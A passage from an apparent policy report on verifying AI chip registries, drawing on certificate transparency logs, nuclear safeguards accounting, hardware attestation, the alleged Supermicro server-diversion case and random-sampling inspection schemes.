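Under RFC 6962, the log's operator returns a signed timestamp immediately and promises to add the certificate within a fixed period, usually 24 hours. A website owner can therefore use a new certificate without waiting for the log, but the timestamp does not prove that the certificate is already in it.

The delay gives an attacker time to use a false certificate before monitors can see it. Laurie and colleagues calculated that this time could reach 48 hours, twice the permitted delay, because operators may also serve a root that is up to 24 hours old. If the entry is still missing after that, the signed timestamp is evidence against the operator.

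A public log exposes tampering only if someone checks it. Sachde (2024), in *Preventing transparency log key misuse with confidential computing*, explains that browsers do not look up every timestamp they receive, because doing so would reveal which sites people visit and would probably overload the logs. Browsers instead require timestamps from at least two logs, so a dishonest authority would need more than one operator to cooperate. In one case Sachde mentions, misbehaviour by a log run by the company WoSign came to light a year after the log issued the timestamp involved.

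The usual penalty is removal from the browsers' lists of approved logs. In July 2025, after a DigiCert log had unrecoverable errors, Ibarra Lopez (2025) announced in *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome* that Chrome would soon stop counting new timestamps from the log. Older timestamps would still count if the certificate had another from a log that Chrome had not retired, so most website owners did not have to do anything. An earlier Chrome notice, *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, said that Chrome responded to almost every incident as if it were deliberate.

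### The logs in 2026

Most known log failures have been accidents. Ayer, in *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, counted 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, of which 16 were fatal to the log. In six cases the log never included certificates for which it had issued timestamps, and in four it published inconsistent roots. Ayer attributed only one failure to a security compromise. Two came from cosmic rays, which can flip a bit in a computer's memory. In 2016 an operator accidentally created a split view by using a real log's signing key for a test log.

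Even a small error can force an operator to retire a log. *Retire halloumi2026h2* (van Pelt, 2025) records that a software bug put incorrect data into two entries of a log, numbers 4,357,956 and 4,552,365. The operator, IPng Networks, retired the log and planned a replacement. It could not simply correct the entries because it had already published roots that covered them.

Browsers can tolerate this because there are several logs and certificates expire within about a year. Each log accepts only certificates that expire within a set period, typically six months, and its operator can shut it down afterwards. Chips stay in use for years, so a chip registry would need a second log running in parallel, or a way to copy millions of entries into a new log and prove that the copy was complete.

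Newer designs remove some common causes of failure. *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025) announced that Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, would make its original logs read-only in November 2025 and shut them down in February 2026. The logs were costing almost a million dollars a year, and each held 7 to 10 terabytes in a database. Their replacements store the tree as fixed files, or "tiles", of 256 hashes or certificates each, which any ordinary web server can deliver. The new logs also withhold the timestamp until the entry is in the tree, so it is no longer just a promise to add the entry later. The authority waits a little longer for the timestamp, typically a second or two in Cloudflare's version. Ayer estimated that this change, together with simpler storage and better protection against configuration mistakes, would have prevented 12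 to 18 of the 23 failures.

A chip registry would be small compared with certificate logs. *DigiCert working to address log issues* (2025) reports that a single log had reached 1.25 billion entries, more than the company had ever tested for. The hypothetical registry with 120 million entries would be less than a tenth of that size.

The next step may be to combine certificates and logs. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) describes certificates that consist mainly of an inclusion proof. A single signature could cover millions of them, and an authority could not issue one without logging it. Google was testing the design with Cloudflare in February and planned to start a public rollout in early 2027.

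### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

A log can work as intended and still take a long time to expose a problem. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the Croatian certificate authority Fina CA issued 12 certificates for 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare uses that address for a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. Fina said the certificates were for internal testing and that someone had entered the addresses incorrectly. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse.

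Anyone could read the certificates in the public logs, but the matter became widely known only on September 1, 2025, when somebody posted about it on the forum Hacker News. The first certificate dated from February 18, 2024, more than 18 months earlier. Fina had revoked several of the certificates within minutes of issuing them, but others stayed valid for weeks or months.

Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice the problem because it runs its own logs and a monitoring service that warns customers about unexpected certificates. However, the service did not send alerts for certificates issued to numerical addresses. Cloudflare also had too many legitimate certificates for its staff to review every alert, and it had not built good enough filters, so it had not turned on alerts for all its domains. Outsiders reported the problem on September 2 and 3, but staff misjudged the first two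 reports. A message to a public mailing list then reached the right team, which identified nine of the certificates within an hour and a half.

Even this late discovery involved some luck. The main browsers did not trust Fina by default, although Microsoft did, and most programs that use 1.1.1.1 do not require certificates to be logged. Fina could have left these certificates out of the logs, and they would have worked just as well for those programs.

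To detect a problem in a log, someone has to read it and know what should be there. An outsider might find it odd that a Croatian certificate authority had issued a certificate for 1.1.1.1, but only Cloudflare could be certain that it had never requested one. Keeping up with the logs also takes substantial work. Ayer's company, which runs a monitoring service, has a 51-terabyte database of their contents.

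A chip registry also could not rely on the buyer and seller to report every false entry. Website owners want to find false certificates because they risk being impersonated. A company would have a similar reason to object if someone registered a fake sale of its chips. But a company that smuggles its own chips benefits from a false entry, as does its buyer, and neither will report it. The registry would therefore need monitors with information from other sources, such as a manufacturer's shipping records or an inspector's count.

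### Tamper-evident, tamper-proof and true

transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency* calls the logs "tamper-proof", which is too strong. A tamper-proof record would be one that nobody could alter. The operator of a log can alter or delete anything on its own computers, and so can an intruder with enough access. The log is *tamper-evident*, meaning that outsiders who have kept earlier roots can detect the change. If the operator destroys the data, the roots show that records once existed but cannot restore them. For that, someone must have a full copy.

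Neither term means that the entries are true. The logs preserved Fina's certificates, although Fina had never checked that the applicant controlled 1.1.1.1. A chip log would likewise preserve a false statement that chip 4711 is in Malaysia and provide a valid proof of its inclusion. In the terms of section 1, the log protects record integrity but not correctness. It can still help an investigation, because a signed false statement is hard for its author to disown.

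An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, but not that it is the latest entry for a chip. For example, a proof might show that the registry recorded chip 4711 as being in Malaysia in March. If the owner registered a sale in June, the March entry and its proof would remain valid, and a careless reader could mistake the March location for the current one. To find the latest entry, the reader has to search all the later entries, ask a monitor that has done so, or use an additional index that the operator can prove is complete. Searching the log cannot reveal a chip that has no entry.

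## Counting chips and measuring nuclear material

An append-only log can preserve a count of chips, but it cannot make the count accurate. How accurate a count can be depends largely on what is being counted. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) distinguishes items, which can be identified individually, from bulk material such as powder, liquid or gas. Fuel assemblies and sealed drums are items. Loose fuel pellets can be counted, but they are bulk material if they are not individually identified. By the same rule, a crate of AI chips without readable serial numbers would be bulk material.

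This difference determines how to interpret material unaccounted for (MUF). According to the IAEA handbook, a plant that handles bulk material will normally have some MUF, like the 60 kg in section 2. At a facility that holds only items, any nonzero MUF is a sign of a problem, such as a bookkeeping mistake, that someone should investigate.

### A 1 percent error at a reprocessing plant

The expected discrepancy can be very large at a reprocessing plant, where workers chop up spent reactor fuel, dissolve it in acid and separate the plutonium. Much of the plutonium is in solution, so the operator has to calculate the amount from the volume of liquid and the concentration in samples. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that the operator of a small plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, filtered the samples before analysing them, so the analysis missed any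 plutonium in undissolved bits of fuel. These particles probably contributed to the plant's discrepancies, but the amount was almost impossible to measure.

When a plutonium reprocessing plant closes its material balance, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of 1 percent. This figure is a standard deviation, so an honest operator should see a discrepancy larger than 1 percent about one time in three. The Karlsruhe plant produced around 300 kg of plutonium a year. One percent of that is 3 kg, less than half of the 8 kg significant quantity.

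The same percentage is far more serious at Japan's Rokkasho plant. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), a think tank whose experts toured the site, the plant is designed to recover up to 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. One percent of that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. This calculation is still based on the plant's design, as nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026) reports repeated delays in completing it.

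An operator who removed 8 kg a year from such a plant would shift the balance by only a tenth of a standard deviation. The IAEA calls hiding a theft this way "diversion into MUF". More frequent balances make it harder. About 670 kg of plutonium would pass through the plant in a month, and 1 percent of that is 6.7 kg. The IAEA therefore uses "near-real-time accountancy" at some large plants, in which the operator continually shares detailed inventory data and estimates whatever it cannot measure inside the equipment. Small thefts could still add up over many months, especially if the instruments always err in the same direction.

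### A balance for one data centre

A data centre can use the same formula with chips instead of kilograms. The figures here are invented:

| Entry | Chips |
|---|---|
| Physical inventory at the start | 10,000 |
| Plus chips received | 2,400 |
| Minus chips shipped | 600 |
| Minus chips scrapped | 50 |
| Book inventory | 11,750 |
| Minus physical inventory now | 11,730 |
| **Chips unaccounted for** | **20** |

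Measurement error cannot explain the 20 missing chips. Staff might skip a chip or scan one twice, but they can repeat the count until two teams agree. Reweighing powdered nuclear material on the same faulty scale, by contrast, only repeats the error.

The next step is to compare the list of registered chips with the list of chips found. Suppose 23 registered chips are absent and three unregistered chips are present. Staff discover that 14 of the absent chips went to a repair depot without anyone recording it. The manufacturer replaced another three, and the replacements are the three unregistered chips. After staff record these changes, the book inventory is 11,736 and six chips are still missing. Investigators can find out who last handled each of the six, and inspectors elsewhere can watch for their numbers.

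If someone had stolen 20 registered chips and replaced them with 20 unregistered ones, the count would still have matched the books, so counting alone would not have revealed the theft.

Suppose a plant making plutonium fuel processes 100 kg of plutonium and cannot account for 20 grams of powder. The IAEA's expected uncertainty for such a plant is 0.5 percent, or 500 grams here, so the missing 20 grams may be only a measurement error. Powder also has no serial numbers to look up, so nobody can say who handled it last.

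A chip registry should not use the tolerances that nuclear accountants need. One percent is 117 chips in this data centre's book inventory, but 200,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents in section 1, enough to equip 40 sites of 5,000 H100s each.

### What counts as one chip

Exact counting requires everyone to agree on what one chip is. Factories produce chips on discs of silicon called wafers and cut each wafer into pieces called dies. A package contains one or more dies, usually with memory. Packages sit on circuit boards, and boards go into servers. A server with eight packages of two dies each could count as one item, eight or 16.

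| Unit | Advantage | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Inspectors can count it without opening anything | Someone can remove or replace the chips inside |
| Board | Technicians can often swap it in one piece | Different models carry different numbers of chips |
| Package | It normally stays intact throughout its working life | Inspectors may have to open the server to see it |
| Die | A registrar can follow it from an early stage in the factory | Inspectors cannot easily see it inside a finished package |

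The package is probably the most practical unit to count. It resembles a fuel assembly, which operators keep intact while moving it and using it in a reactor. Nvidia's B200, which has two dies in one package, would be one item, and its entry would state the number of dies. The entry could also name the server that holds the package. If technicians moved the package to another server, they would record the change without altering the total, as nuclear operators do when they regroup material into new batches.

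Factories are harder to account for, because nobody knows how many dies on a wafer work until someone tests them. A factory that makes 1,000 wafers with 60 dies on each would have 42,000 working dies if 70 percent worked and 43,200 if 72 percent did. If the true figure were 72 percent, a dishonest manager could report 70 percent and remove 1,200 working dies as scrap. To prevent this, a registrar would have to count every die, including the rejects, and require evidence that the factory had destroyed the rejects. Some rejects are only partly defective and can still go into weaker products, so they would need a separate category.

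Scrap is hard to track in nuclear accounting too. The IAEA expects an uncertainty of 0.3 percent at a uranium fuel plant, but 4 percent at a separate scrap store and 25 percent at a separate waste store. One solution, which may also suit chip factories, is to give a large plant one material balance area for processing bulk material and another for storing and assembling finished items. A chip factory could keep one balance for dies in production and a stricter one for finished packages.

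Repairs can also confuse the accounts. When a manufacturer replaces a faulty chip, the customer's chip count stays the same, but the register needs one entry for the old chip's departure and another for the new chip's arrival. The repair depot needs its own balance, or a chip could stay listed as "under repair" indefinitely. For broken chips that an owner keeps in a storeroom, the registry could copy the IAEA's category of "retained waste", which covers material that an operator considers unrecoverable for the time being. Such material leaves the inventory but stays under safeguards, which is also sensible for chips that somebody might later find a way to repair.

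A simple count treats a new chip and a much slower old one as equal. Nuclear operators face a similar problem with enriched uranium, so they report both its total weight and the weight of the isotopes that can sustain a chain reaction. A chip registry could likewise report the number of chips and their total performance in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimates for smuggled chips imply an average of about 1.4 H100-equivalents each. The count would help investigators find missing chips, and the performance figure would help them judge how much the loss matters. The performance figure would be approximate, because one chip can be faster than another at some tasks and slower at others.

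It is also unclear when an old chip should leave the register. Uranium-235 leaves the accounts as a reactor consumes it, but a chip may still work long after newer chips overtake it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) proposes having inspectors watch the destruction of discarded chips, or requiring owners to store them until they are unusable or obsolete. Obsolescence is a risky criterion because if developers learn to train a given model with half as much computing power, an old chip becomes twice as useful for training it. A registry should therefore base exemptions on what a large number of old chips could still do, not just on their age.

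### How many missing chips would matter

Baker's work also suggests a possible chip equivalent of a significant quantity. In a rough calculation of inspection costs, Baker assumed that a serious treaty violation would require 10,000 to 100,000 AI chips for a year. Baker notes that Google used about 6,000 chips for two months to train its PaLM language model. That is 1,000 chip-years, a tenth of the lower figure. Governments would need a much better basis for a treaty than this assumption.

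The threshold has to include time as well as the number of chips. 40,000 chips can do as much in three months as 10,000 can in a year, if they work together equally well. An annual stocktaking might therefore discover 40,000 missing chips only after the forbidden training run had finished. A treaty would need to set a number of chips of a given performance, how long someone could use them, and an inspection interval short enough to catch the fastest plausible run.

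The 20 missing chips in the example are 0.2 percent of Baker's lower figure, but 500 data centres that each lost 20 would reach it. The IAEA uses the term "protracted diversion" for a series of small removals that add up to a significant quantity. A registrar should therefore add up unexplained losses across all sites. This is easier with chips than with powder, because a missing chip can stay on the list until someone finds it, while a surplus of powder at one plant can cancel out a loss at another.

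Baker recommends updating the threshold as training methods become more efficient. If the number of chips needed for a forbidden run halved every year, a threshold of 10,000 would need to fall to 1,250 after three years. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) recommend reviewing such rules at least once a year because they can become too strict as well as too loose.

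A falling threshold could eventually force a registry to cover other processors. Sastry and colleagues saw no fundamental barrier to training a model on many linked gaming processors, although it would be less efficient. They also estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips produced in 2022. At that ratio, a registry of all high-end chips would have to track over 100 times as many items as one limited to data-centre AI chips.

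### Where the comparison with uranium holds and where it breaks

Sastry and colleagues compare computing power with uranium in an appendix. Enriched uranium and advanced chips are both difficult and expensive to produce, and both have peaceful and harmful uses. Each also has a measurable quality, such as the enrichment of uranium or the number of operations a chip performs per watt. The supply of chips may be easier to monitor because some steps in their production depend on a single company. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between six and 59 manufacturers.

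The two fields are also politically similar. Baker points out that inspectors in both have to check companies as well as governments, protect sensitive information, and withstand serious efforts by states to deceive them. These similarities support using nuclear reporting procedures as a model for chips.

However, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, a chip is more like a centrifuge, which enriches uranium, than like the uranium itself, and a data centre is more like an enrichment plant. To make a bomb from the uranium at the fuel plant in section 2, someone would have to remove it for further enrichment, which would change the plant's true balance. But a data centre's owner can carry out a forbidden training run without removing or using up any chips, so the MUF at the next stocktaking would be zero. A treaty on training would therefore also need evidence of how owners had used their chips,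 such as the accounts of chip-hours that Scher and Thiergart propose.

Chips and nuclear material also differ in what they are used to make. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone with a copy can use the model with far less computing power than training required. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious nuclear parallel. Weapon designs can also spread as information, but a state that obtains one still needs the material and the ability to build the weapon. If inspectors recover missing chips after a training run has ended, they will still not have recovered the model trained on them.

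Chips are also harder than nuclear material to detect at ports and borders because they are not radioactive. Baker adds that centrifuges producing weapons-grade uranium scatter distinctive particles that inspectors can detect some distance away, and finds no obvious equivalent for AI.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) reviews 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes. Many depend on measuring nuclear material, but several do not, including the analysis of public information and voluntary reporting. Krawec adapts the physical inventory listing into a confidential report of all the hardware in a data centre, from chips and memory to networking and cooling equipment. The extra detail could be useful, because far more cooling than a site's declared chips need could be a sign of undeclared chips. But Krawec rates the report's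 feasibility as low, because it requires a central body with the power to make companies submit it.

Chips emit no radiation, which also makes counting them less reliable. An inspector can use a radiation detector to check whether a fuel assembly contains nuclear material, but no such detector can distinguish a working AI chip from a dummy in the same casing. The inspector has to rely on other tests and on the chip's identifier, which someone may have copied from another chip.

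## Tying a record to a physical chip

A count of chips is unreliable if some of them could be dummies with copied serial numbers. An inspector therefore needs *identity binding*, which is evidence that connects an entry in the record to one particular object. A tamper-evident log doesn't provide this evidence, because moving a serial number to another object doesn't change the log's root hash.

Owners can swap the chips inside a server, which is another reason a registry has to record chip packages and not just servers. Customers usually buy whole servers, each with its own serial number. If a registry recorded only those numbers, an owner could replace a server's eight new chips with eight old ones, and the entry would still match the server.

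### Labels and numbers in the silicon

A printed label is the cheapest way to tie a record to a chip, but also the cheapest to forge. An inspector can read it by eye or with a barcode scanner, without powering on the chip. Holograms and special inks make a label harder to copy, but they may not stop someone from moving a genuine label to another chip. Labels help honest companies keep track of their chips, but they are weak evidence when a company wants to deceive inspectors.

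A number inside the chip is much harder to move to another chip. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, nacicankaya describes the electronic chip identifier (ECID), which the factory writes into each die by permanently changing tiny fuses. This happens during wafer testing, before the die is packaged. The ECID typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on the wafer, so no two dies should have the same one. An inspector can read it through test pins on the circuit board without opening the package. If a package has two dies, the registry would need to list both numbers.

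nacicankaya infers from industry practice that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, has such identifiers and a record of them, and urges it to publish a cryptographic commitment to that record. The fuses change in only one direction. Someone could spoil an identifier, but turning it into a different chosen number would take specialised laboratory work on each chip and might leave traces. That would be very expensive for thousands of chips.

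However, the identifier is not secret, so a counterfeit could report a number copied from a genuine chip. Reading an ECID can distinguish one genuine chip from another, but it is weaker evidence that a chip is genuine.

### Keys that answer a fresh question

A secret key avoids this problem because a chip can prove that it has the key without revealing it. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain that each GPU in these two families has a key fused into it. The families include the H100, H200 and B200. The key supports *attestation*, in which a chip produces a signed report about itself:

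1. The inspector's computer sends the GPU a random number, called a nonce.
2. The GPU returns a report containing the nonce and measurements of its firmware and settings, signed with its key.
3. The computer checks the signature, and checks that the key's certificate leads back to Nvidia and that Nvidia has not revoked it.
4. It confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, so the report cannot be a recording of an old answer.
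5. It compares the measurements with reference values from Nvidia.
6. The inspector compares the chip's identity with the registry.

According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, the results include the hardware model and a unique identifier, and show whether the chip's protection against unauthorised firmware is on. They can also include identifiers for the connections between a GPU and the switches that link it to other GPUs, which might help an inspector confirm that the chips in a server belong together.

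Nvidia built attestation for customers who process confidential data on rented machines, but an inspector could use it too. Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example* describes the same process for Blackwell as for Hopper. According to Intel, one request can cover up to eight GPUs, the number in a typical AI server. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes attestation for several of the company's network cards and switches, using an industry standard called SPDM. Other manufacturers can adopt the same standard, but their products differ. Google, for example, uses its own security chip, Titan, to identify the hardware in its data centres. A registry covering several manufacturers would have to require a common method or accept several.

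To forge an attestation, someone would need to extract the key from a genuine chip or obtain a key that the manufacturer uses to certify chips. Extracting a chip's key is likely to be difficult and provides only one false identity. A stolen certifying key could create identities for any number of nonexistent chips, much as the DigiNotar intruder created certificates for websites. Nvidia has a separate certifying authority for each facility that manufactures its switch trays. If it did the same for GPUs, it could respond to a theft by revoking one facility's certificates, but this would include the certificates of genuine chips made there.

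### What attestation leaves open

An inspector who uses attestation has to trust Nvidia's design, its certificates and its reference values. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that a lack of public specifications makes independent analysis difficult, so it pieces the system together from scattered sources. A government that suspected Nvidia of helping the United States would want more openness. Nvidia's employees are another risk. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted eight people over server exports to China, and Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports that one was a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office. The charges do not suggest that anyone misused a certifying key, but they show why a registry should not depend on one company's staff.

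Inspectors who used Nvidia's online verification service would also give the company information about their inspections. According to the service's privacy notice, Nvidia collects certificates that uniquely identify each GPU, along with internet addresses. Inspectors who wanted to keep confidential which GPUs they chose to inspect would need to check the reports with their own software.

Genuine chips can fail the attestation test even when nobody has tampered with them. One cause, according to an Nvidia advisory, is a repair feature that permanently switches off faulty memory, a change that older driver software does not recognise. A failed test is a reason to update the software and test again, just as an unexpected reading from a nuclear plant's scale is a reason to repeat the weighing.

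The main gap is that a valid report does not show where the chip is. It shows that a genuine chip responded to the query, but that chip may not be the one in front of the inspector. If the server is connected to a network, the response could come from another country. An inspector can reduce this risk by isolating the server from outside networks and querying it directly. The server does not need an internet connection, because the inspector can take the signed report away and verify it later.

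### Fingerprints from manufacturing

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit that derives an identity from tiny random manufacturing differences between transistors. In one common type, each memory cell tends to settle at either 0 or 1 when the power comes on, and the pattern differs from chip to chip. Some cells vary from one start to the next, so the chip uses error correction to recover the same result each time. It can turn that result into a key for signing attestations.

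With a physical unclonable function (PUF), the chip does not have to store the key while its power is off, which makes the key harder to steal. The signed report would look the same to the inspector as one from a chip with a fused key, and would be just as weak as evidence of location. "Unclonable" is too strong a word, because researchers have copied or mathematically modelled some designs. How hard a PUF is to forge depends on its type. PUFs could improve future chips, but a registry would not have to wait for them, because the fused key that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe is already enough for attestation.

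### How the IAEA identifies fuel and seals

IAEA inspectors also check both the serial number and the physical properties of nuclear fuel. Manufacturers engrave a serial number on each fuel assembly, and inspectors compare it with the operator's list. They can use a camera to read the number on an assembly in a storage pond. They can use neutron measurements to check that a new assembly contains the expected uranium. For spent fuel, they can look for Cherenkov light, a faint glow that intense radiation produces in water.

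However, someone could swap the numbers of two similar assemblies without changing either measurement. This matters little for the material balance if both assemblies contain the same amount of uranium. A false number would matter more if an operator moved one assembly between two sites so that inspectors counted it twice. The IAEA can prevent this by inspecting both sites at once or by sealing the assembly in place at the first site. Attestation would make double counting easier to detect with chips, because a chip would give the same identity at both sites.

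Each seal needs a unique identity, or a dishonest operator could break it and replace it with a copy. One long-used IAEA seal is a metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire. Technicians photograph random marks inside the cap before they issue it. An inspector later removes the seal and returns it to the IAEA, where technicians compare the marks with the photographs. Another type uses a fibre-optic cable. Closing the seal cuts some fibres at random, creating a pattern that inspectors can photograph and check on the spot. Like a PUF, both seals rely on a random physical pattern being easier to record than to reproduce.

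A similar seal on a server rack could show that nobody had opened it since the last inspection. The seal would have to cover every way in, including the back. Seals suit servers in storage much better than those in a working data centre, where technicians would break a seal every time they replaced a failed part.

| Binding | What a successful check shows | How to read it | Cost of forging |
|---|---|---|---|
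| Printed label | The object carries the listed number | By eye or with a scanner | Very low |
| Electronic chip identifier | The object reports the listed number | Through test pins on the board | High to alter in a genuine chip, lower to imitate |
| Device key with attestation | A genuine chip with the listed identity answered this query | With power and suitable software | High for each chip, unless someone steals a certifying key |
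| PUF | The same, with a key derived from the chip's physical structure | With power and suitable software | Usually high, but depends on the design |
| Seal | Nobody has opened the container since an inspector closed it | By eye, camera or electronic reader | High only if inspectors check its random features |

### The Supermicro case

American prosecutors allege a fraud that exploited the weakest binding in the table. In March 2026, the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The statement refers to Supermicro only as "the U.S. Manufacturer", but the company has confirmed the connection.

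According to the charges, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and falsely claimed it would use them itself. Supermicro shipped the servers through Taiwan to the buyer. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Epoch AI's figure of about 80,000 chips would correspond to 10,000 eight-chip servers at an average price of $250,000 each.

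Supermicro's compliance staff became suspicious. They held back shipments and began audits as the orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. The indictment accuses Chang of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that suggested the buyer had enough data-centre space. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* adds an allegation that one auditor was off site, being entertained at the buyer's expense, when he should have been inspecting.

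The defendants allegedly also staged thousands of non-working replicas where the servers were supposed to be. Some stood in a rented warehouse for a company audit in August 2025. Prosecutors say Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection that December, using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers. Surveillance cameras filmed them. The Department of Justice does not specify whether the stickers came from real servers. *Supermicro launches internal probe after cofounder’s arrest* (Gerut, 2026) describes packaging labels that the group removed and then put on the replicas, which suggests that at least some of the labels were genuine.

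It is less clear how well the replicas worked. The Department of Justice describes the December staging as an "attempt to pass" the inspection. Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, went further in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (2026), writing that the schemes had deceived both the federal authorities and the company's compliance team. Liang had an interest in presenting Supermicro as a victim.

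Most of this remains unproven. Sun first pleaded not guilty but changed his plea on October 8, 2026. He admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). He is due to be sentenced in September 2027, and Chang has not appeared in court (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and faces trial in March 2027 (Gerut, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, 2026). Supermicro is not a defendant, and an investigation led by its board found no evidence that its current senior managers knew of the scheme.

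### What different checks would have shown

If the allegations are true, a perfect log of every server's serial number would have shown that Supermicro sold the servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which declared them to be in its warehouse. The log would not have revealed that the servers were missing. Nobody would have needed to alter an entry, so every inclusion and consistency proof would have been valid. The log could have helped later, if investigators had found one of the servers in China and looked up its last declared owner.

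An inspector looking around the warehouse would have seen the right kind of boxes, with machines of the right shape inside. If the numbers on the stickers matched the log, checking them would have made the deception more convincing. Opening the machines might have exposed it, depending on how much of the inside the makers had copied. A better replica could contain broken chips or cheap imitations, so even looking inside would not prove that the machines were genuine.

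A powered-on query would have been much harder to pass, because the replicas did not work and could not have produced a signed answer. An inspector who chose servers at random would have found repeated failures, and faulty drivers would have been unlikely to explain them all. Random selection matters because the owner could otherwise keep a few real servers ready for the test. The number of servers to test depends on how many replicas there might be among the real ones.

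The technology for this test already existed. The indictment concerns H100, H200 and B200 chips, all from the two families that support attestation. The inspector would have needed to unpack the chosen servers, supply enough power and install the right software. That is a lot of work for one box, but modest given that the contents are worth $250,000.

A query over the internet could have given the opposite result, because the real servers were allegedly in China, where their chips could still have signed valid answers. If a regulator had emailed fresh nonces to the buyer, the buyer could have returned genuine reports from the missing chips. A "friendly" auditor could have done the same while claiming to be in the warehouse. The test would have needed an honest inspector on site, or separate evidence of where the answers came from.

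Seals could have reduced the auditors' work. Inspectors could have queried the servers before shipping, packed them and sealed the boxes, as the IAEA can do with nuclear material for export. For servers supposedly still in storage in August, the auditors would then have had to check only the seals. If a box lacked its original seal, they would have unpacked the server and switched it on. A hair dryer is enough to move a sticker to a replica, but whoever staged the warehouse would also have had to reproduce the random marks in thousands of seals.

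## Checking declared chips by inspection and random sampling

Querying servers while they are powered on can expose a dummy, but a large data centre has too many servers for inspectors to query them all. They can check a random sample instead and calculate how likely it is to reveal a fraud of a given size.

### How many chips to check

Inspectors pick chip identifiers at random from the owner's declaration and ask to see those chips. Statisticians call this attribute sampling because each check establishes only whether an item has a certain attribute, in this case being present and genuine. A single failed check shows that something in the declaration is wrong.

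Suppose an owner declares N chips, D of them are missing, and the inspectors check n. Each missing chip has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying out of the sample, so the chance that all D stay out is roughly (1 − n/N)^D. If the inspectors are willing to accept a chance b of missing the fraud, the number of checks they need is

n = N(1 − b^(1/D))

For a data centre that declares 10,000 chips, with b set at 0.05, the formula gives:

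| Chips missing | Checks needed for a 95 percent chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 500 | 60 |
| 100 | 296 |
| 10 | 2,589 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

Sampling can therefore find large frauds with few checks, but it is poor at finding small ones. The number of checks needed depends mostly on the share of chips that are missing. If an owner declared a million chips and 50,000 were missing, 60 checks would still be enough. For a gap as large as Megaspeed's in section 1, with 50,000 of 136,000 chips somewhere else, nine random checks would be enough.

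The formula assumes that every check gives the right answer. If the inspectors' test recognises a dummy only half the time, they need about 120 checks instead of 60. If they only read labels, and the dummies all carry the right labels, they won't find any dummies however many chips they check.

Inspectors can also spread the checks over several visits. With 100 chips missing, one visit with 60 checks has a 45 percent chance of detecting that a chip is missing. Five such visits, each with a fresh sample, raise the chance to 95 percent and take almost the same total number of checks as a single large visit would need. But somebody could be using the missing chips in the meantime.

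### Inspections to catch a forbidden training run

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a scheme that checks what chips have been doing as well as where they are. (Chinchilla is a language model.) At random moments, each chip's firmware would save a hash of the part of the model then in its memory. The owner would keep records of every training run, so that inspectors could later match the hashes to the records. An inspection has three steps:

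1. The inspectors choose a serial number at random, ask for that chip and check its number. This shows that the owner has not secretly sold it.
2. They read the saved hashes and ask the owner to show which training run produced each one.
3. They examine the chip for signs that someone has interfered with its firmware protection.

The last step is necessary because Shavit does not expect attestation to stop a determined government. An owner with unlimited physical access to a chip can undermine its security features, but most ways of doing so cause damage that is hard to hide from someone who later examines the chip. Tamper-evident packaging would make the damage even harder to hide.

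Owners may not want foreign inspectors in their data centres. Shavit suggests that they could instead remove the storage drives from the chosen servers and send the servers to a neutral site. The START treaties are a precedent for intrusive random checks, as Russia let American inspectors examine its missiles in exchange for the right to inspect American ones.

To work out the sample size, Shavit first calculates the fewest chips that could carry out a forbidden run. A run of H operations lasting T days needs at least H/(aT) chips if each chip performs a operations per day. Shavit assumes that the chips always work at full speed, which favours the cheat. Shavit also assumes that each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, so about 95 percent of the chips used for a month hold at least one. The results below are for a 90 percent chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end.

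| Training run | H100s needed to complete it in a year | Checks a year among 100,000 chips | Checks a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 10 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM | 82 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| About 10^25 operations | 314 | 771 | 77,200 |
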